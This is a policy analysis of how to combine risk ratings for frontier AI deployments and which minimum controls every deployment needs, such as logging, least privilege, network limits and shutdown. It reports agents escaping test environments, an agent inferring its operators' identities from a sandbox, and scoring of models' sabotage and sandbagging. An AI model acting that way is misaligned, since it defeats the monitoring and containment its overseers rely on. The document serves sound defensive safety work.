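A product suits conditions that must all hold before a single harm can happen. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, use one to score models on that risk:

*LoC* = *M* × *C* × *E*

*M* is misaligned motive, the extent to which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. *C* is its capability to cause harm, and *E* is its ability to evade monitoring. Each ranges from 0 to 1. A model with 0.8 for motive, 0.8 for capability and 0 for evasion scores 0, whereas averaging the ratings would give 0.53. Huang and colleagues argue that such a model remains controllable because its monitors would catch it.

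Across 13 models and 400 simulated cases, a model's overall score had a correlation of 0.84 with its average failure rate. A case counted as a failure if the model completed a harmful objective and the monitor missed it. For individual pairs of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57.

This is useful evidence that the three factors matter together, but weak evidence for multiplying them in particular. Huang and colleagues built each scenario from one aspect of each factor, and their definition of failure already requires both harm and evasion. A test designed this way favours a rule that requires all the conditions at once.

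The formula also uses averages, which can hide a severe result. *E*, for example, is the mean of five aspects. The tested models averaged 0.71 for awareness of their situation but 0.18 for deliberately underperforming on tests and 0.21 for sabotage. A model that was excellent at one kind of evasion and poor at the other four would get a modest *E*, even though it may need only one. For a specific scenario, Huang and colleagues replace these averages with the scores for the relevant aspects, which is the better practice.

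Multiplying fractions also makes the overall scores look small. The models scored between 0.06 and 0.17 overall, and a model with 0.55 on every factor would score 0.17. Anyone who read 0.17 as "17% of the maximum danger" would be badly misled.

A formula like this belongs within the rating for loss of control. An assessor could use it to help decide whether to give Q a 4, then use a different rule to combine that rating with Q's other ratings.

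### A product with a cap

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, mix a product and a sum. They classify AI agents in banks by impact (*I*, from 1 to 10), autonomy (*A*, from 1 to 5) and tools (*T*, up to 20):

Score = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*

Each tool adds to *T* according to what it can do. A tool that only reads internal data adds 0.5, and one that takes irreversible actions, such as executing a trade, adds 5. The maximum score is 38. Agents at 28.5 or above go into Tier 1, the strictest in this scheme, and agents below 15.2 go into Tier 3.

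The cap on *T* stops a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. One agent in the example indexes logs and documents, and has an impact of 2, an autonomy of 1 and 60 read-only tools. Simply adding the tools to the product gives 32, close to the scores of the agents that execute trades and decide on credit. The capped formula gives 9.2 and leaves the indexer in the lowest tier.

In Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula, tools can add at most 8 points to an agent's score. That is too few to take an agent with negligible impact and autonomy out of the lowest tier, but it can move an agent that is already near a cut-off into a higher one. The formula therefore doesn't support their claim to prove that tool breadth alone can never lift an agent's tier. In their example, an agent that reports on the bank's capital scores 29.0 with its tools and is in Tier 1, but would score 24.0 without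 them and be in Tier 2. By the same calculation, seven of the 17 agents in the example would be in a lower tier without their tools.

Twenty-three read-only tools would be enough to move the capital reporter into Tier 1, even though the tools are harmless. A developer who wanted the lower tier could therefore bundle several functions into one tool, which would lower the count without reducing what the agent can do.

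Multiplying impact by autonomy creates a different weakness. If a person must approve every action, an agent with an impact of 9 scores at most 13.4, whatever tools it has, and stays in the lowest tier. That is reasonable only while reviewers examine the actions properly. If they start approving everything without checking, the agent becomes more autonomous in practice, but its recorded score stays the same.

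### Letting one rating limit the others

The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a gated rule for rating jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the draft, called the Jailbreak Rating Framework, which deals with cyber misuse. It rates four things from 0 to 3:

- *Capability gain* is what the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. A 3 means that the model performs about as well as it would without safeguards.
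- *Capability scope* is the range of tasks it opens up. A 0 means one specific action or target, and a 3 means at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign.
- *Ease of deployment* is how easily an attacker can use it.
- *Ease of discovery* is how easily someone can find it.

The first two ratings measure severity, and the other two measure likelihood. The framework adds them to get a final rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other ratings.

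The Forum wanted that limit because simply adding the ratings can rank a less dangerous jailbreak higher. A jailbreak with no capability gain and a 3 on everything else would score 9 out of 12, while one that unlocked the model's full cyber ability but rated 1 on everything else would score only 6. The first might help someone flood a website with traffic, which, as Tom's Hardware notes, attackers can already pay for elsewhere. Gating keeps its popularity and convenience from making it look more dangerous than the second.

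The gate depends on a rating whose baseline moves as other tools improve, so the same jailbreak could rate lower in 2028 than in 2026 without becoming any less harmful. This is the "risk creep" problem again, and because the rating controls the gate, it affects the whole result. The framework is also unfinished. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on it in the meantime. Anthropic has published an early draft of its own jailbreak severity framework, which it has been developing with partners.

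When a risk depends on a necessary condition, other factors should not raise a deployment's rating for that risk unless the condition is met. For example, if a model adds nothing to an attacker's existing options in biology, a huge user base should not raise its biological rating. But a low biological rating is no reason to lower a high cyber rating.

### An average that never changes the tier

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses an average with an override, which it calls the "critical dimension" approach. An organisation rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve features, including autonomy, reversibility, access to sensitive data and blast radius (the scale of potential harm). These features describe the deployment's design, unlike the threat dimensions used for P, Q and R, but combining them poses the same problem.

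An agent is in the low tier if every rating is 1 and the average is below 1.5. It is in the medium tier if its highest rating is 2 or the average is at least 1.5. It is in the high tier if any rating is 3 or it operates with full autonomy.

The average rating never affects an agent's tier, although ARC defends it as a way to distinguish medium from low. If every rating is 1, the average is 1.0 and always passes the test. If the highest rating is 2, the agent is in the medium tier whatever its average, and a single 3 puts it in the high tier. ARC therefore assigns tiers by the highest rating, with some additional checks on autonomy.

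The worked examples confirm this:

| Type of agent | Total | Average | Highest rating | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 28 | 2.33 | 3 | High |
| Tool-using agent | 25 | 2.08 | 3 | High |
| Physical agent, such as a vehicle | 23 | 1.92 | 3 | High |
| Decision support | 17 | 1.42 | 3 | High |
| Transaction agent | 15 | 1.25 | 2 | Medium |
| Knowledge assistant | 14 | 1.17 | 2 | Medium |
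| Coding assistant (autocomplete only) | 14 | 1.17 | 2 | Medium |

Decision support is the best argument for the override. It handles regulated data, such as medical records, and gets a 3 for data sensitivity, but the average alone would hide that score because it falls below 1.5.

Two of the other results are doubtful. ARC says elsewhere that an autocomplete tool should fall in the low tier, but the example puts it in the medium tier because it keeps some memory within a session and sees confidential code. The transaction agent gets a 1 for the authority to act, which ARC reserves for read-only or advisory systems. But ARC defines transaction agents as able to execute purchases and payments, and it describes a 3 as full authority to execute transactions. With a 3, this agent would be in the high tier, like four of the other six.

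P, Q and R would all end up in that tier. P serves the public, so its blast radius is rated 3. Q's blast radius is also 3 because it can change the systems behind all of its developer's models. R works on other organisations' systems, so its reach is rated 3. The ratings record useful differences between the three, but a shared tier doesn't show them.

### Three rules from government

US federal agencies use the highest-rating rule for information security. Under FIPS 199, a 2004 standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency separately rates the possible loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, moderate or high. Under FIPS 200, issued in 2006, the whole system takes the highest of the three ratings, which determines the agency's starting set of security controls.

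An agency might rate a public flood-warning website low for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and high for availability. A leak would do little harm because the warnings are already public, false information would do more harm, and an outage during a flood could lead to deaths. Under FIPS 200, the site as a whole is rated high, so its starting controls include strict confidentiality measures that it hardly needs. NIST allows agencies to relax controls that serve only a lower-rated objective if a risk assessment supports the change.

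CNSSI 1253, the corresponding instruction for national security systems, keeps the three ratings separate. The website would keep its ratings of low, moderate and high, and each would determine the controls for its own objective. This gives 27 possible combinations instead of three levels. It takes more work to administer, but it applies strict controls to the objectives rated high.

Frontier deployments would gain even more from separate ratings, because their safeguards overlap less. For example, a filter for questions about pathogens does not prevent Q from damaging its developer's infrastructure, and P can still produce propaganda if a person has to approve Q's changes.

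Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment takes the additive approach. Federal departments complete this questionnaire when they plan to automate administrative decisions. The answers earn points for risk, and the total, as a percentage of the maximum, determines one of four impact levels:

| Level | Share of the maximum score |
|---|---|
| I | 0–25% |
| II | 26–50% |
| III | 51–75% |
| IV | 76–100% |

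The questionnaire also awards points for mitigation, such as consultation and data safeguards. A department that earns at least 80% of those points can deduct 15% from its risk score. A system at 58% then drops to 49.3%, which moves it from Level III to Level II. With 79% of the mitigation points, it would get no deduction and stay at Level III.

An additive questionnaire suits a government that must sort many ordinary systems, most of which raise a mixture of moderate concerns. It is a poor model for catastrophic risk because many minor answers can outweigh a grave one, and no single grave answer can put a system in Level IV. The deduction also combines inherent and residual risk in one number.

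### Why the numbers are not quantities

All the sums, averages and products above treat the labels 1 to 4 as amounts. These labels are *ordinal*, which means they rank the levels without fixing how far apart they are. Ordinal ratings support comparisons such as "higher than", but addition needs equal steps between the levels, and multiplication also needs a true zero. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems with methods that ignore this. A risk matrix is a grid that combines two ratings, usually likelihood and impact, into one level of risk.

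Ranking deployments by sum depends on the numbers used to label the levels. If the four levels were labeled 1, 3, 4 and 5, P's sum would be 11, and Q and R would have 10 each. If the labels were 1, 2, 3 and 10, P would have 8, and Q and R would have 14 each. P moves from highest to lowest even though the deployments and the order of the levels stay the same. The highest-rating rule puts P below Q and R under any labels that keep the order.

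Adding ratings is sound when the scales are logarithmic, so that each step up multiplies the underlying quantity by roughly the same factor. The car-safety standard ISO 26262 adds ranks for the severity of a hazard, exposure to it and the driver's ability to control it. Krisper describes all three scales as logarithmic. Adding ranks on such scales amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them, which makes sense for three factors of one hazard. Adding P's four ratings would amount to multiplying four different harms together, which would be meaningless.

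*Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (Braband, 2016) identifies similar faults in a draft of IEC 62443-3-2, a security standard for industrial control systems. The draft multiplied likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. It then divided the product by 4, subtracted 0.25 and rounded down to get the required security level, which was capped at 4. A critical impact with a remote likelihood and a trivial impact that is certain to happen both have a product of 5, so both require Level 1. A major impact with a remote likelihood has a product of 4, so it requires Level 0, which means no protection.

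Braband also showed that two scenarios can have the same score even though one carries almost a thousand times the risk of the other. This figure comes from a typical example that used the kind of numerical values found in standards.

A matrix can even reverse the order of two risks. In an example that Krisper takes from Anthony Cox's 2008 paper "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?", one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably count as frequent. The small spills would count as negligible in severity and get a medium risk rating, while the large spill would get a high one. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

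Cox also found that a matrix can perform worse than random choice when its two inputs are negatively correlated, meaning that one tends to be high when the other is low. Capability and number of users often follow this pattern in frontier deployments, because developers often give their most dangerous capabilities to the fewest people. Multiplying capability by reach is least reliable in these cases. For example, R has strong cyber abilities and a few vetted customers, while P has weaker abilities and a very large number of public users.

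Defenders of risk matrices reply that coarse classes are usable when numbers are lacking. Krisper acknowledges that people value the method for this reason, but he found mostly arguments in its favour and little or no evidence that it works. He would replace the matrix with estimated ranges and probability distributions, run many simulations, and compare the resulting losses with what an organisation will accept.

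For frontier AI, the defenders are more convincing on this point. A simulation needs a basis for its probabilities, and there are no records of past AI-enabled pandemics from which to estimate them. An assessor could still provide ranges, but many would be guesses expressed more precisely. Krisper concedes that numerical methods also miss factors and that it takes a long time to learn whether an estimate was right.

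The lack of numbers justifies using classes, but not doing arithmetic with them. Braband would likewise keep the risk matrix, because it is so widely used, but drop the calculation and have assessors consider each threat in turn. His main complaint about the draft standard was that its formulas produced unjustified accuracy and let users avoid thinking about security.

The combining rules differ in how comparable the ratings must be. Adding the ratings assumes that every step on every scale represents the same increase in seriousness. Taking the highest rating requires only a common order, so that a 3 for cyber is roughly as serious as a 3 for biology. This is still hard to judge, especially when different teams write the two scales. A profile doesn't require ratings to be comparable across dimensions, because each rating leads to measures for its own dimension.

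### The crowded top tier

A serious drawback of the highest-rating rule is that the top tier fills up as designers add dimensions, because a deployment needs only one top rating to enter it. Suppose a deployment has a 10% chance of a top rating on each dimension, independent of the others. Then 34% of deployments reach the top tier with four dimensions, and 72% do with twelve. Real ratings are not independent, but the top tier still grows whenever a deployment with no top rating on the existing dimensions gets one on a new dimension.

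Rating errors also tend to raise the tier, because one rating that is too high is enough to raise it, while one that is too low often makes no difference because another rating is higher. If assessors also choose the upper end of every uncertain range, they add caution to a method that is already cautious. Reviewers may then spend as much time on an ordinary tool with one debatable rating as on a deployment that could do catastrophic damage.

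ARC considers the complaint that its rule is too restrictive, using the example of software that listens to medical consultations in Britain's National Health Service. The service introduced the software despite its high-risk features, and it has made clinics more efficient. ARC replies that no number of low-risk features should offset a high-risk one, and that an early warning gives developers time to build protections. The first point is a good objection to averaging, but neither explains how a limited number of reviewers should handle a top tier that contains most deployments.

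Linked agents make the crowding worse because ARC gives a system of several agents the highest tier of any member, on the grounds that a high-risk agent can affect the others. Narayanan and Nagaraj address the same danger but let each agent keep its own tier. If one fails a test, their scheme blocks every agent that depends on its output, directly or indirectly. In their simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked six others and left ten running. They also calculate a score that adds 15 points for each failed agent upstream and 5 for each blocked one. They do not use this score to decide what to block, because three blocked agents would count as much as one failed agent.

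A system in a crowded tier can also become more dangerous without changing tier. Suppose Q's developer gives it R's model, which is trained to find and exploit flaws. Q's profile could change from 1, 2, 4 and 1 to 1, 4, 4 and 1. Q would be much more dangerous, but its highest rating would still be 4.

Raising the cut-off for the top tier would put fewer deployments in it, but those that fell below the new line would lose protection. Keeping the profile of ratings is a better remedy, because the developer can apply demanding measures to the one dimension that needs them.

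### Using the profile to choose measures

Braband describes a practical way to do this. IEC 62443 has seven groups of security requirements, such as user authentication, system integrity and data confidentiality, and sets a level from 1 to 4 for each. His method starts every group at 1, since he thinks any safety-related system needs at least basic protection. The assessor then looks at each threat scenario. If one reveals a weakness in authentication and user rights, for example, those two levels rise to 2 and the rest stay at 1. The assessor checks every scenario again after each change, because a measure that fixes one problem can affect another.

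Some evidence suggests that separate ratings lead to better choices. Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B further training to reduce misaligned motives. Training on all five aspects of motive cut its failure rate from 32% to 25%. Training on only the three aspects where the model scored badly achieved the same reduction and did less damage to its general abilities. Its average on five benchmarks fell from 86.2 to 85.7 after training on three aspects, and to 83.5 after training on all of them. The study covered only one model in simulated scenarios, but the researchers could not have identified the three weak aspects from a single score.

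Someone still has to decide how senior an approver each deployment needs and whether it may launch at all, and a profile alone doesn't always determine the answer. Four levels on each of four dimensions give 256 possible profiles, and many pairs of them have no natural order. For example, P is worse than Q for manipulation but better for loss of control.

The highest rating is a sensible basis for those decisions. Because R has a cyber rating of 4, the most senior reviewers would review its launch and it would need the strictest cyber measures, but its biological safeguards could stay at the level required for a rating of 1. Reviewers one level below would handle P and concentrate on manipulation. This arrangement only compares ratings and doesn't add them up.

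It needs an added rule for dangers that interact, as R's cyber skills do with the limits on its targets. A scheme could raise the loss-of-control rating by one level for any deployment that has a cyber rating of 4 and acts through tools. R's profile would then be 1, 4, 3 and 1. Its highest rating would not change, but its developer would have to strengthen containment as well as vetting. Such rules should be few and written in advance, each with a stated reason, so that assessors cannot invent them to reach a tier they already prefer.

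## The controls every deployment must have

Rating each danger separately allows measures to be matched to each one, but an error in a rating then leads to the wrong measures for that danger. If an assessor wrongly gives Q a 1 for loss of control, Q gets almost no containment, regardless of its other three ratings. The universal minimum would still apply to Q.

Each control in the minimum set needs a reason to be included, because a developer that added every top-tier control to the set would have to pay for those protections on every harmless tool it runs.

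### Reasons for including a control

One good reason to require a control in every deployment is that it limits harm when the risk tier is wrong, as when Q can change only the systems it needs for its current task. Another is that it produces the evidence needed to notice the mistake. Without a record of Q's actions, nobody will learn that it has been changing systems outside its task, and the rating will stay the same.

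Controls on shared assets belong in the minimum for a different reason. P and Q run on the same weights, so a thief who copies them from P's servers also has Q's model. Every deployment that uses those weights, including P, must therefore secure them to the standard required for the highest-rated one.

Every minimum control should have a low cost, but low cost alone doesn't justify requiring one, because a control that achieves nothing only adds paperwork. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, sets five tests for government action on automated AI research. One is that a measure should have low costs, or clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely. The same test suits minimum controls, because most of the deployments that must have them will never come close to causing severe harm.

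Some controls also take too long to build for a developer to wait until a rating rises. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that most of the safety practices they considered need more than two years of preparation. The need to start early is even clearer for logs, because no one can go back and record what a system did last month.

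### Precedents in laboratories and government computing

Biological laboratories have combined minimum controls with risk tiers for decades. The main US guide, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, defines four biosafety levels, and the same core practices apply at all four. Workers wash their hands after handling material, do not eat or drink in the laboratory, never pipette by mouth, and decontaminate surfaces after a spill. Level 2 adds safety cabinets for work that could release infectious droplets, level 3 adds controlled airflow, and level 4 adds sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply.

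Even biosafety level 1 needs the standard practices, because microbes that rarely harm a healthy adult can infect people with weak immune systems. Handwashing also works when a sample is mislabeled, and the minimum controls for AI must likewise work when a deployment is put in the wrong risk tier.

Unlike a microbe in a laboratory, an AI agent can gather information about the system that contains it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put an agent in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Minimum controls for agents therefore have to protect the controls themselves, for instance by keeping logs where the agent cannot edit them.

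NIST's SP 800-53B, issued in 2020, provides a more detailed model from government computing. It sets a baseline of controls for each of the low, moderate and high ratings described earlier. The low baseline has roughly 150 controls and enhancements, the moderate one about 290 and the high one about 370. The higher baselines build on the low one, so the low baseline works as a minimum. It includes event logging, incident reporting, and approval by a senior official before a system goes into operation.

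NIST also has a group of programme management controls that belong to no baseline. An agency applies them across the whole organisation, whatever the rating of any one system. They include an inventory of the agency's systems. Keeping the inventory separate from the baselines makes sense because an agency must know a system exists before it can rate it.

Agencies then *tailor* a baseline. They can drop a control that does not apply, such as wireless rules for a system without wireless, or replace one they cannot implement with an equivalent. They can also inherit "common controls" that another part of the organisation already provides. An *overlay* is a ready-made tailoring for a particular technology or setting. In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper proposing overlays for five uses of AI: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of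 AI developers. NIST had not yet written the control sets.

Tailoring keeps a long list of controls workable, but it could leave too little of a short one. A product team under pressure will find reasons why logging does not apply to its product. Under a minimum for frontier AI, teams should be able to replace a control but not drop it, and someone outside the team should approve each replacement.

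NIST's low baseline leaves out two controls that look essential for AI agents. The first is *least privilege*, which means giving a user or program only the permissions its task requires. The second is blocking all network traffic except what an administrator has allowed. Both start at the moderate baseline. Leaving them out is defensible for ordinary low-impact software, which mostly follows the steps its programmers wrote, but agents look for other ways to complete a task when the expected one fails.

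In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies want designers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They recommend least privilege, single-use infrastructure, and strict lists of permitted network destinations, with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway.

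### Nine candidates

The table tests nine commonly proposed controls against these reasons. The checks in the last column are illustrative.

| Control | What every deployment needs | Main reason | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | An entry with the model, tools, permissions, users and ratings | Evidence: nobody can control a deployment they don't know about | Search computing bills for model use that has no entry |
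| Named owner | One person, with a deputy, who can order a stop | Limits harm: someone has to act on a warning | Call the owner at night |
| Access control | Only authorised people and systems can use the deployment or reach the weights | Protects shared assets | Try a former employee's login |
| Least privilege | No permission that the task doesn't require | Limits harm | Compare the permissions granted with those in use |
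| Logging and monitoring | A record that lets an investigator reconstruct events, kept out of the system's reach | Evidence | Reconstruct an old session from the log |
| Restricted network access | Connections only to listed destinations, or through a monitored gateway | Limits harm | Try an unlisted address from inside |
| Incident reporting | A channel for staff, users and outsiders, and someone who answers it | Evidence | Send a test report and time the response |
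| Shutdown | A stop that the system cannot block, and a way to cancel its credentials | Limits harm | Hold a drill |
| Check before release | Confirmation that the other eight work | Limits harm, and catches some errors before they matter | Ask an outsider to repeat part of it |

All nine pass, but several pass only in a modest form. Restricted network access is the most difficult. P has no tools, so the control does not burden it. Q needs to reach little beyond the developer's infrastructure, so an administrator can list the permitted destinations. R has to reach whatever systems its customers have authority to test, so its list changes with every job. A research assistant that browses the web could not work from a list. The minimum should therefore require a list by default and allow a monitored gateway where a list would defeat the deployment's purpose.

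Full isolation is much more demanding. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI's work to contain its research models suggests that developers may now need substantial computing resources and slower training cycles to keep autonomous models contained. Full isolation should therefore be required only in some risk tiers.

Logging conflicts with privacy. A useful record for Q covers commands, changed files and, where available, the model's written reasoning, while a useful record for P covers private conversations with many members of the public. The minimum should specify what an investigator must be able to reconstruct and limit how long the developer keeps the record. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile any duty to preserve evidence with their privacy and data-minimisation duties before an incident, because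 following the agencies' practices would mean keeping reasoning traces, model checkpoints and even rejected tool calls.

The agent must not be able to alter the logs, wherever they are stored. In September 2026, OpenAI suggested write-once storage for transcripts, in guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It also recommended an alert that contacts someone on call and automatically pauses the affected run. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, but both ideas would work for Q with little change.

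A developer's incident reporting channel should cover actions an agent takes because of an attacker's hidden instructions. The three agencies exclude these from their definition of a "control incident", which is significant *uninstructed* action by an agent that compromises the limits its operator has set, because the attacker instructed them. That exclusion helps researchers who study misaligned behaviour, but developers need to report these actions too. Planted instructions are the main reason for Q's cyber rating of 2, and a successful attack would be strong evidence that the rating is too low. The minimum should also include near-misses, which the agencies define as well, because they provide evidence before anyone gets hurt.

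A shutdown control takes the least work to provide when deployments share it. OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that stops further model output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a command, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so individual research teams do not have to build their own. But every team then depends on one mechanism, which needs frequent testing.

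Stopping a model's output doesn't undo its earlier actions. If Q has started a job on another server, the job keeps running after Q stops. The agencies' practices therefore also call for cancelling any credentials the agent has accessed, rebuilding compromised environments, and removing code that could reopen access later. The minimum controls must at least include cancelling credentials, since an administrator can do that in minutes.

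The check before release can be short. It covers whether the register entry is accurate, the owner can be reached, the logs record what they should, and the stop works. The agencies propose much the same check for restarting after an incident, in which the operator validates monitors, logs, network limits, shutdown mechanisms and permissions. A developer that can do this after a failure can also do it before launch. Higher tiers may require capability tests and safety cases in addition to the pre-release check.

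The last column requires a demonstration rather than a document, to prevent the box-ticking that critics of checklists worry about. A developer could complete a form by listing a log that nobody reads or an owner who has forgotten the appointment. To demonstrate that a monitor works, a developer can replay a known incident, as OpenAI did after its agents broke out of a test environment in July. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the upgraded system could have raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the first escape, and more than 30 hours before the agents reached another company's servers.

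This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, on an incident it had already studied when it improved the system. A new kind of failure might go unnoticed. Outside testers can reduce that uncertainty, and the AI Security Institute has had a team attack the internal monitors of frontier companies. Smaller developers will not get that attention, but they can at least have one group of staff try to get past monitors that another group built.

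Most firms of ten people build on someone else's model, and they could inherit much of the nine-control minimum from the provider, as a US agency inherits common controls. The provider can supply access control for the weights, basic logs and a way to stop the model. The firm would still have to name an owner, limit the permissions it grants, and keep a register that may have only one line. Whether the protection is worth even that effort depends on how often these controls prevent harm, which the report discusses later in the comparison with single scores.

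### What frontier AI bodies have proposed

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies, universities and civil-society organisations, published an early version of this structure in October 2023. Its guidance for foundation models separated baseline practices from enhanced ones and varied with a model's capability and how the developer released it. The guidance was voluntary and came out before agents could do much unsupervised work, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

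Clymer and colleagues use "minimum" in a different sense. Their proposal, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries, covers AI agents that do AI research. It sets two capability thresholds and calls for four measures, two by the time the agents reach each threshold.

| By the time agents can ... | Developers should ... |
|---|---|
| Automate most internal research and engineering | Understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained, tested and assured; detect agents that seriously misuse computing power |
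| Dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic capabilities | Quickly tell their home government about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from such research; secure critical AI software against theft by people or AI systems |

A developer reaches the first threshold when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity in software research more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers would. To reach the second, harder threshold, agents would have to gain catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, using less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training and with help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Clymer and colleagues define catastrophic capabilities as the ability to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They accept that the second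 threshold may never be crossed.

Because the measures depend on capability, a scheme covering all frontier deployments would require them only in some tiers, so Q would need them but P and R would not. The proposal still suggests one improvement to the minimum controls. Clymer and colleagues want developers to know whether agents are running unauthorised training or using large amounts of computing power to find ways around oversight. Ordinary command logs could fail to reveal this, because each command may look harmless on its own. A record of how much computing power each deployment uses, and for what, would be easy to add and would also reveal deployments missing from the register.

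They also warn against relying on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. This matters for the check before release because if Q's developer uses another copy of the same model to review Q's logs, the two could share a flaw. The agencies' practices address this by having people verify key facts and using models from a different family for cross-checks.

The British government is moving more slowly towards a common list. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the document as guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate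 models. The institute hopes to develop practices with companies that could later inform formal technical standards, and does not want to impose requirements.

That approach suits controls that are still changing, such as monitors for agents. It is less suitable for simpler controls, such as a register and a named owner, because these do not depend on unsettled research and a government could require them now.

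OpenAI has described its practice in more detail than any other developer. In its November 2026 account, it arranges its protections in four layers, so that when one fails, the others can prevent harm, limit the consequences or alert staff. A minimum standard can follow this principle without adopting the same layers, by requiring at least one control that works when another has failed. For example, Q's stop should work even if Q's monitor has not detected the problem.

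Of OpenAI's practices, its monitoring rule comes closest to a universal control. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI required enhanced monitoring for advanced models that could use external tools. By the end of October, The Tribune reported that monitoring covered every evaluation and reinforcement-learning run with models at least as capable as GPT‑6 Astra, along with all internal traffic from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In the November account, monitoring also covers all internal deployments that use tools.

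A rule based on tool use still works when the assessor has misjudged the model, because anyone can verify whether a deployment uses tools. Deciding whether a model is "at least as capable as Astra" takes judgement, which can be wrong in the same way as a rating. However, a rule based on tool use would leave out P, whose highest rating is for manipulation, which needs no tools. A minimum for all deployments should therefore require some monitoring of P as well, even if it only looks for accounts that produce persuasive messages in bulk.

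OpenAI itself calls for less than this from the rest of the industry. It believes that all developers should monitor their *most capable* models.

### What state law requires

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, places some duties on all frontier developers and others only on large ones. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

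| Every frontier developer must ... | A large frontier developer must also ... |
|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new frontier model, covering its intended uses and the restrictions on them | Add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and of the part outside evaluators played |
| Report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Publish and follow a framework that covers thresholds, safeguards, weight security and incident response |
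| Avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Refrain from punishing employees who report serious dangers | Give employees an anonymous channel for such reports |

Only one of the nine candidates, incident reporting, clearly appears in the left-hand column. The duties on every developer concern disclosure. Large developers must also manage risk, mostly under rules they write themselves and then have to follow. No developer has to keep a register of deployments, limit an agent's permissions or show that its shutdown works, unless its own framework requires it.

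*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that California chose this approach deliberately, to generate evidence about AI risks before settling on stricter policy. The law lets companies design their own practices and gives public bodies a role in verifying what they claim. That is reasonable for thresholds and safety cases, on which experts disagree, but less convincing for logs. If a developer has kept no record of what its agents did, the state has little to verify and will collect less of the evidence the law was meant to produce.

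New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it now uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. It sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has followed with Senate Bill 315, and Singer and colleagues count both states' frameworks among those California's law inspired.

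The revenue threshold partly answers the objection about cost, because it spares smaller developers the heavier duties. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A company that earned $400 million last year and offers a model like R would have no statutory duty to publish a framework. That is tolerable if every developer already has basic controls, but much less so if the duties shared by all developers are only to publish and report.

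Companies may also treat a legal minimum as the most they need to do. Those that compete on speed have a reason to do only what the statute requires, particularly if compliance would help them in court. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond the law, but no law obliges the company to keep the framework ambitious, and other companies may not have one.

Voluntary standards can push developers to do more than the statute requires. The National Law Review predicts that the agencies' ten practices will become a benchmark for whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably, even though the agencies say the practices have no legal force. If courts and insurers adopt them, a developer that does only what the statute requires could still be liable. A regulator can also strengthen the minimum by revising it on a fixed schedule and adding controls from the higher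 tiers as those controls become cheap. Without those tiers, the regulator would have no obvious source of better controls.

### Deployments the minimum can miss

Minimum controls based on the usual definitions of deployment would miss some of the most dangerous deployments. California defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so Q would not count, despite its loss-of-control rating of 4. A large developer would still have to assess and report on internal use, but a smaller one would not.

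Internal models can be more dangerous than public ones. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) says that a model can do damage before release through theft, misuse by insiders or harmful action by autonomous systems. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* adds that researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the refusals of the public product. A rogue employee or intruder who gains access to such a version faces fewer obstacles to misusing it than customers do with the public product.

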